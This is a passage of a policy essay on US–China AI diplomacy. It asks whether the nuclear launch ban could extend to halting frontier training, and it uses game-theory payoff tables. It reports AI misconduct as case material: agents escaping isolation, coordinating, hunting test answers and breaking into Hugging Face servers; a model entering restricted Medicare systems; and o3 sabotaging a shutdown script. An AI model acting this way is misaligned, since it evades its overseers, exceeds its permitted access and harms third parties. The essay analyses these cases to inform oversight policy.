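The parties could instead widen the principle from human control of nuclear weapons to human control of AI. The Chinese account of the September 2026 summit already uses the broader wording, that AI "must be kept under human control". Xi came closer still to training in his public remarks that day, when he spoke of ensuring that "the development of AI is always under human control", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He may have meant the progress of the whole industry rather than individual training runs, but his wording is still broader than the Lima statement's, which mentions development only in connection with military AI.

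American officials have used similar language. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, his account of the Shenzhen understanding, carried by AsiaOne, covered only military decisions. Neither government has explained what should happen if humans lose control.

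The lost control rule would require both countries to stop frontier training when an AI system escapes human control to an agreed degree. The first premise, that the ban restricts only the role a government gives a system, does not apply to this rule, because the wider principle covers a system wherever it is, including in a laboratory with no customers. The premise that removing a system from its role fixes the problem does not apply either, because taking an escaped model off one job does not repair the model or the training that produced it.

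The parties would first have to agree on what losing control means. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues require that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. A bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 uses a much looser definition, which includes any system that behaves contrary to human instruction. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that answers in English when the user asked for French. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, says policymakers have to act without "an actionable, shared understanding" of the term.

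Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer the most detailed material for a threshold. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, and list seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend
- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
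- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time

They then grade the evidence from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work. At level 1, the warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in everyday use, and level 3 includes several incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 adds widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

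The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a good test of the scale. In May and June, the company began reinforcement learning runs for several research models it did not intend to release. Agents that it had tried to isolate found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. In July, while taking a very difficult hacking test, agents began to pool their discoveries, divide up the work and look for answers on other companies' systems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Some agents objected to breaking in and refused to take part, but others went ahead and gained access to dozens of Hugging Face servers.

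On one reading, the incident was level 4. The agents acquired resources without permission, coordinated to get around human control, pursued a goal that training had unintentionally rewarded, and did measurable harm. On another reading it was level 1, because it began in internal tests and no customer was using the model. Humans had lost control by the Senate bill's definition, but not by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues', because OpenAI eventually stopped the agents and quarantined the main model's parameters. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models present the possibility of loss of control, which suggests that it did not think loss of control had already happened.

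A threshold set at full loss of control would be close to useless, since by then a halt might no longer help and there might be nobody able to enforce one. By contrast, a halt at level 1 would already have started. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found in February 2026 that all seven indicators had already appeared somewhere, in experiments or in everyday use, so a halt set that low would in effect be unconditional. That leaves levels 2 to 4, where the grading depends most on judgement. In a further case, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, again during internal training and testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington and Beijing would argue over whether two such cases amount to a "consistent pattern".

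Timing would be a problem even with a perfect definition. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and some of the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was, and testing resumed. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in. A halt triggered by OpenAI's report would have begun almost eight weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI had good monitoring software but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

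The rule could also punish the developers who look hardest for escapes. Suppose two companies each have ten escapes a year, and one detects 80% of them while the other detects 20%. If five reported escapes trigger a halt, only the first company would trigger it. Good monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of what it takes to run the models being monitored. The parties would have to require a minimum level of monitoring and let outsiders check it. Otherwise, companies would have reason to monitor less, both to avoid a halt and to save computing power.

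The new US–China incident channel might provide a starting point, because officials need a threshold for it anyway. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Beijing have yet to agree on which incidents to report or how to respond. If they agreed on how serious an incident must be to warrant a phone call, they could later set a higher threshold on the same scale for halting training. A mistaken call would do little harm, so they could learn from several before using the scale to halt anyone's training.

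### Making developers show that humans keep control

Under all the rules so far, training continues until somebody demonstrates a danger. The parties could reverse this and let a developer start or continue a large run only while independent reviewers accept the developer's evidence that humans could keep control of the resulting model. The halt would then depend on what people know about the model, so even a safe model would have to wait if nobody could show that it was safe. This avoids the second premise, that a trigger must depend on a property of the model or the training run.

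OpenAI has already applied a version of this to itself. In August 2026, it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it tested the security of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This clears up some of what outsiders could not tell in July. The indicator was evidence of alignment and working safeguards, the measurements came from the smaller runs, and the scope was one very large run. OpenAI still decided for itself whether the evidence was enough, and it did not publish how much it would require.

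The company uses the same principle on a much smaller scale in its monitoring. Staff on duty are expected to pause the activity if a severe alert goes off and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. In July, doubt had led to further testing instead.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she sees pacing AI development as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than as a fixed delay. On that view, setting a resumption date makes little sense, since the wait might range from a week for a developer with good evidence to years for one with none.

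A company has trouble keeping such a rule on its own. In February 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Its explanation began with the case of a single developer pausing to put safety measures in place. A rule that bound every leading developer in both countries would remove much of the worry about pausing alone.

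The hardest part is the standard of proof. A record of safe training cannot meet a demanding one, because there are too few frontier runs. If 20 comparable runs have finished without a serious loss of control, the most that anyone can conclude with 95% confidence is that the risk per run is below

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 clean runs. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on smaller models, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and tests of the monitoring. They would have to assume that the larger model will resemble the smaller ones, which is what is in doubt when a developer scales up. The rule would become an unconditional halt if reviewers rejected that assumption, but if they accepted it too easily, developers would write long safety documents and carry on as before.

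A developer also cannot show that nothing will go wrong, so it needs a list of particular failures to rule out, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or learning to evade its monitors. The US–China dialogue could draw up that list. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* proposed that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The stated aim was to create the space needed to keep AI under human control despite competition, which is close to the purpose of this rule. However, agreeing on the definition of a concern is still several steps short of requiring developers to rule it out.

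The United States and China have some common ground on testing AI for extreme risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for these risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said their results were similar to his company's. If laboratories in both countries can independently get similar results, reviewers might not need to trust a single national test. Carnegie, however, rejects any deal that would trade American chips for Chinese safety commitments, and considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable.

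In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe taking the Institute for Security and Technology's warning method to Shanghai and Beijing in April. They left convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue on loss of control. Their evidence is largely private conversations at conferences, and they had gone to make the case for cooperation, so it is stronger evidence of willingness to talk than of willingness to halt training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting smaller, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

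The official agenda is also narrower than the rule requires. Bessent spoke in November of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", which would let developers train a model first and produce the evidence later. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A rule that stops training by default would be about the strongest constraint of the kind Trump opposed.

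### Ranking the five rules

Of the five, proof of control is the best way to stop dangerous training in time. It is the only one that still works when nobody can recognise the danger, and it makes developers bear the consequences of ignorance, which they are best placed to reduce. The lost control rule comes second. It acts late and depends on honest reporting, but it would be a useful backstop when reviewers accept bad evidence, and the incident channel gives officials a reason to start work on the definitions now.

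The break-in rule is third, because the parties could hardly run the test without exposing their own weaknesses and would rightly want to repair their networks before they stopped anyone's training. The crisis behaviour rule is fourth, because its indicator is unstable and retraining is usually the better remedy. The purpose rule is last, because it would not stop any frontier training.

Judged by how little they add to the launch ban, the rules fall into almost the opposite order. A government that has promised never to let a machine order a launch gives up almost nothing by promising not to build such a machine. Each of the three rules that could sensibly halt frontier training needs a further premise:

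- The break-in rule assumes that no model may be *able* to seize launch authority. The launch ban only forbids governments to grant it.
- The lost control rule assumes that humans must control AI in general, whereas the launch ban concerns one decision about one kind of weapon.
- Proof of control assumes, in addition, that doubt about control is reason enough to stop. The launch ban does not require either government to prove anything, even about its own missiles.

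A government could reject all three premises and still fully keep the promise it made at Lima. It would leave launch decisions to its president, guard its command network, and let its companies train any AI system they liked. A country such as Brazil, which has no nuclear weapons and so no launch decision to protect, could still require its AI developers to prove that humans would stay in control.

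## Why the launch ban was easy to agree and a training halt is not

Neither Biden nor Xi gave up anything he wanted when they agreed to the launch ban in Lima. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the ban did not come from a worry that either country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI. He described human control of the decision as "a good place to start". A training halt would make both countries stop work that their companies are now spending enormous sums on and that both governments want to be best at.

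### A promise that costs nothing to keep

Game theorists compare incentives like these with a payoff table, which lists what each side gets from every combination of choices. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | China abstains | China delegates launch authority |
|---|---|---|
| **United States abstains** | 0, 0 | −3, −4 |
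| **United States delegates launch authority** | −4, −3 | −7, −7 |

A country that delegates launch authority to an AI loses 4 points, because the AI might start a nuclear war by mistake. Its rival loses 3, because the missiles would hit it. If China abstains, the United States gets 0 by abstaining and −4 by delegating. If China delegates, the United States gets −3 by abstaining and −7 by delegating. Abstaining is 4 points better either way, and China faces the same choice. Each country therefore keeps the promise out of self-interest, without inspectors or threats, and has no reason to copy a rival that breaks it.

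Even a concession that gives up nothing can take a long time to negotiate. Xi agreed to the launch ban after "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that at the two governments' AI talks in 2024, American technical experts set out shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about US export controls on AI chips. His account suggests that Beijing may have held back a promise it did not mind making in the hope of getting something in return, though this is only the American side of the story.

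### The case for an automatic response

The table is based on the assumption that the danger of a mistaken launch outweighs any benefit of delegating. Some strategists disagree. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in the magazine *War on the Rocks* that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system to do all three, using preset responses. But Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said the same year that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI.

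China might have a stronger motive than the United States to automate nuclear launch, because it has fewer weapons. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Qi Haotian explains that AI could help the stronger country find and destroy the weaker one's nuclear forces. The weaker country's government might then face a "use it or lose it" choice if it doubted its forces would survive. Qi proposes a mutual promise of no first use, but a frightened government could choose to automate launch instead.

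The strength of this case depends on how likely an attack is. Let A be the chance in a given year that a rival tries to kill the leadership in a surprise strike, s the share of such attacks that an automatic response would deter, and f the chance that the machine launches by mistake. If the two disasters are equally bad, delegating makes sense when

s × A > f

If submarines that can survive a first strike already deter most attackers, s might be 20%. In a calm year, with A at 1 in 1,000, the chance of the machine launching by mistake would have to be below 1 in 5,000. In a year of severe crisis, with A at 1 in 10, a government could accept a 1 in 50 chance, which is a hundred times higher. The Soviet leaders who built Perimeter seem to have reasoned this way, since an official was supposed to switch it on only in a crisis.

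The calculation still overstates the case for automation, because a government that fears losing its leaders has other options. It can authorise surviving commanders to retaliate, as Eisenhower did, or keep a command post in the air. Each option makes automation less useful without making it safer. A crisis also produces more ambiguous warnings, so f would probably rise along with A.

The payoff table therefore describes ordinary times, when Biden and Xi made their promise, reasonably well, but it is less reliable for the kind of crisis in which the promise would matter most.

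### Training while the other side halts

For frontier training, the incentives look more like this:

| | China halts | China trains |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States trains** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Halting together is worth 3 points to each country, because both avoid the expense and danger of a race. A country that trains alone gets 5, because it gains a lead in a technology that both consider decisive. The United States does better by training whether China halts (5 rather than 3) or trains (1 rather than 0). China reasons the same way, so both train and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to halt does not solve it, because each country gains by breaking its promise whatever it expects the other to do. An agreement would need to carry an expected penalty for cheating of more than 2 points, which is what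 a country gains by training while the other halts.

Leaders on both sides talk as if this table described their situation. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Qi expects neither military to make concessions voluntarily, and worries that the two countries could win the race and still end up insecure.

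Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, conclude that the United States should deny China advanced technology and go "as quickly as possible". They expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while Chinese officials helped Chinese companies cheat, leaving the United States with the 0 in the table. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War treaties, which do show that determined governments cheat. They also think inspectors could not monitor computing power, but this is hard to believe of data centres that use as much electricity as a city.

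Their essay contains some evidence against its conclusion. They cite a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 runs when it was told to allow the shutdown. They take this as a sign that controlling the spread of such models is very important. If so, a faster American programme is also dangerous, and their advice does not account for that.

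### If both countries fear a catastrophe

Suppose that frontier training by either country might end in a disaster for both. Let F be the expected loss, meaning the probability of the disaster multiplied by the damage. A 4% chance of losing 100 points gives F = 4. Subtracting 4 from every cell in which anyone trains changes the table to this:

| | China halts | China trains |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
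| **United States trains** | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

Halting together (3) now beats winning alone (1), so neither country wants to cheat on a halt that the other is observing. But if China trains anyway, the United States still prefers to train (−3 rather than −4), because it faces the disaster in either case and would otherwise lose the race too. The right choice depends on what each government expects of the other. Halting is better if the probability that the rival halts is above

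p = 1 ÷ (F − 1)

The formula applies when F is greater than 2. A government needs to be only one-third sure of its rival when F is 4, but two-thirds sure when F is 2.5. If F is below 2, no amount of trust is enough, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma again.

In this version, inspections serve more to reassure each government that the other has stopped than to punish cheating. Promises alone would not reassure anyone, because a country that planned to train would still gain if its rival halted, so it would make the same promise. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues fits this version. It is motivated by fear of human extinction, and it relies on verification because the two governments do not trust each other.

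However, a halt requires both governments to be afraid. If Washington puts F at 4 and Beijing puts it at 0, Beijing trains whatever Washington does. Washington can work this out, so it trains too.

Neither government seems frightened enough at present to agree to a halt. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good". McGuire thinks Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind the United States, which he puts about eight months ahead. Some influential Chinese analysts are more concerned, though they do not set policy. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Chinese think tank, warned in May 2026 that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

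The value of winning alone also depends partly on belief. Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly mention artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle a full range of mental tasks, and that Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy. If so, China might gain less than the 5 in the table from being the only country to train frontier models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. American officials who describe AI as a race could therefore help cause one.

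### An agreement that leaves competition alone

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the two presidents' understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, Reuters reported, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two statements are compatible, because a military can keep a human involved in every major operation while a company trains the largest model in history.

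Lonergan makes a similar point about the dialogue and incident channel that followed the September summit. She classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, partly because they would not change the balance of AI power. She would judge them by whether they make the rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Bessent similarly described the purpose of the incident notifications as a move from "opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

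Cold War governments used many measures of this kind. In 1972, for example, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing or colliding with one another. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy. It lasted because neither side wanted a collision to start a war, just as governments today do not want a faulty program to start one.

The launch ban has most of the features of a confidence-building measure. It is voluntary and non-binding, does not limit capabilities, and gives each government some reassurance about the other's intentions. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the Lima statement with reducing concern that the major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions. The ban resembles arms control in that it forbids something, which a hotline does not, but neither government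 wanted to do what it forbids.

McGuire doubts that the two countries will find many more prohibitions like the nuclear one. He calls that decision "likely a class of one" because he knows of no other military capability where Washington and Beijing would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding does little to contradict him. By Bessent's account it covers major military actions in general, but its only condition is that a human be involved. Both armed forces can still use AI to find targets, plan attacks and steer weapons, so they have not yet given up much.

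### What each government says about limits

Reports disagree about whether Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation of AI. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on notes from the White House press pool, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle" the technology. Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says he opposed "globalist" regulation. A president who objects only to international regulation might accept a strict American law, and China could pass a matching one. But in both versions he rejects any attempt to control or stifle AI, which would surely include a training halt.

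After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. A joint US–Chinese panel with the power to halt training in both countries would be close to what he ruled out. The US government has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

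Xi sounds more open to restraint than Trump, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. They differ less on training, since Xi did not propose stopping any. He told the same gathering that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged the region's economies to use AI to upgrade their industries. Before the presidents met in Beijing in May, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which assumes that both will go ahead with AI development.

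Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments could accept this easily, because neither would fall behind the other by denying a model to terrorists. But Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported before the September summit that both leaders seemed uninterested in a slowdown and perhaps hostile to it, despite appeals from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, saw an opening only for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

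Chinese experts who favour cooperation also propose narrower measures. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends joint exercises, exchanges on safety testing and a way to report incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the launch ban by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines.

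Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai insists on reciprocity. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had defined alone, and she does not want safety to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI or open-source models. A halt triggered by an American test and based on American evidence would not meet her conditions.

Scientists have gone further than officials. Chinese and Western researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued a statement in Beijing with red lines for AI systems themselves, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). These red lines are closer to the indicators that a halt trigger needs than anything in the leaders' statements.

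### Stepping stone or substitute

Many advocates of cooperation treat the launch ban as a first step. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed using it as the basis for an official dialogue on military AI. CNAS suggests that Trump and Xi reaffirm human control, have experts work out what it requires in practice, and then extend the talks to conventional weapons. Officials could discuss, for instance, what to do if one country's drone ship collides with the other's, or an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. Chatham House thinks the Lima statement may have mattered most because it showed that agreement was possible, and it thinks further talks could lead to an AI hotline.

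Regular talks can also be useful whatever their subject. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the United States and China need to make a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. Officials who have met many times know whom to call and what the other side means by its terms.

Events since Lima give this view some support. The presidents agreed on a dialogue in May 2026, an incident channel in September and, by Bessent's account, a rule for major military actions in November. Shortly before the September summit, a group of American and Chinese experts proposed requiring human control of consequential cyberattacks as well as nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. AsiaOne noted that the group's work helps inform official discussions, so the proposal may have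 contributed to the broader rule Bessent described two months later.

But the launch ban did not lead directly to these agreements. After the Geneva talks in May 2024, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, partly because the administration in Washington changed. By the time talks resumed, AI was far more capable, and the Chinese essay on loss of control cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how quickly the risks were growing. New fears about AI may have done more to restart the talks than the launch ban did.

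Cold War history supports the same conclusion. McGuire notes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The following year, the two countries set up a hotline and signed the partial test ban. Chinese leaders have never experienced such a crisis with the United States, and McGuire thinks this is partly why they distrust arms control.

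All the steps so far have also been towards more rules on use and more ways to communicate, and supporters do not promise anything else. CNAS recommends military AI as a subject for talks partly because the two countries could make progress "without putting unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation", and says the talks would at best help to prevent or contain crises. Perry World House likewise sees more potential for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on other areas of AI. Negotiators could take every step these groups recommend without getting closer to a training halt.

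A less hopeful view is that an easy agreement can take the place of a harder one. Leaders want an achievement to announce, and once they have one, the public may stop asking for more. The partial test ban is the best historical example. It removed most of the fallout that had frightened people, and the comprehensive treaty took another 33 years. Bessent counted the Shenzhen understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, although it would not slow the training that AI companies had asked governments to help pace.

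Still, a small agreement can displace a larger one only if the larger one was within reach. Neither government appears to have considered a training halt and then settled for the launch ban. Trump opposes controls on AI for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. It would be better evidence of displacement if an official had argued that training limits are unnecessary because humans already control the weapons, but Bessent did not say that. So far, the launch ban does not seem to have much affected the prospects for a training halt.

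Whether talks could help seems to depend on which payoff table applies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a better relationship with China's negotiators would not change the American choice, because training is better for the United States whatever China does. If both governments fear a catastrophe, the same relationship could raise p, each government's confidence that the other will stop, perhaps enough to make halting worthwhile. Talks could also raise F if scientists from one country showed the other convincing evidence of danger. That would matter much more than a hotline, and it is a reason to include people who test frontier models as well as diplomats.

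### What China would want in return

The tables give both countries the same payoffs, but China is behind. A halt that froze both countries where they stood would preserve the American lead. If that made a joint halt worth only 1 to China instead of 3, while training alone was still worth 5, China would prefer a joint halt only if F were above 4, twice the threshold for the United States.

Dodge and Hochberg claim that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. That follows only if China expects to cheat successfully. If the United States and China both observed a halt, China would stay in second place, so better inspections would make the deal less attractive to Beijing by making cheating harder.

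Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down if doing so leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten throttling, meaning deliberately holding back Chinese AI, to get a deal in which both countries slow down. China would then have to compare a joint slowdown with a race in which it was falling further behind, and it might prefer the slowdown.

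In the table, a threat like this lowers what China gets from training by some amount T. The United States could also offer a benefit, B, if China halted. China then prefers a joint halt when 1 + B is greater than 5 − F − T, or

F + T + B > 4

If Beijing puts F at 1, the threat and the benefit together must be worth more than 3 points. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an imagined agreement that relies more on B. China monitors a slowdown that falls mostly on American companies, and might also receive the previous generation of AI models or a share of the economic gains. Beijing makes the threat in that scenario, though, having said it will go to war if American development continues.

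The United States does have leverage. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms, and that much tighter export controls could widen the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24 months. He too wants to use this pressure to get China to negotiate, but he would tighten the controls first and negotiate only once Beijing was worried enough about American AI to want limits on it.

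That order creates a difficulty for Salib's bargain. A threat gives China a reason to halt only if halting would remove it. If the United States restricts Chinese AI as hard as it can regardless, as Dodge and Hochberg recommend, China loses T whether it trains or not, so T drops out of the comparison. Washington would have to both show that it could tighten the controls and credibly promise to hold back if China halted. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt that promise, since many American supporters of export controls want them for their own sake. The pressure could also convince Beijing that it is in a race after all.

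Biden and Xi did not need such a bargain in Lima. They agreed on the launch ban even though, as the White House acknowledged, they still disagreed about export controls on advanced chips.
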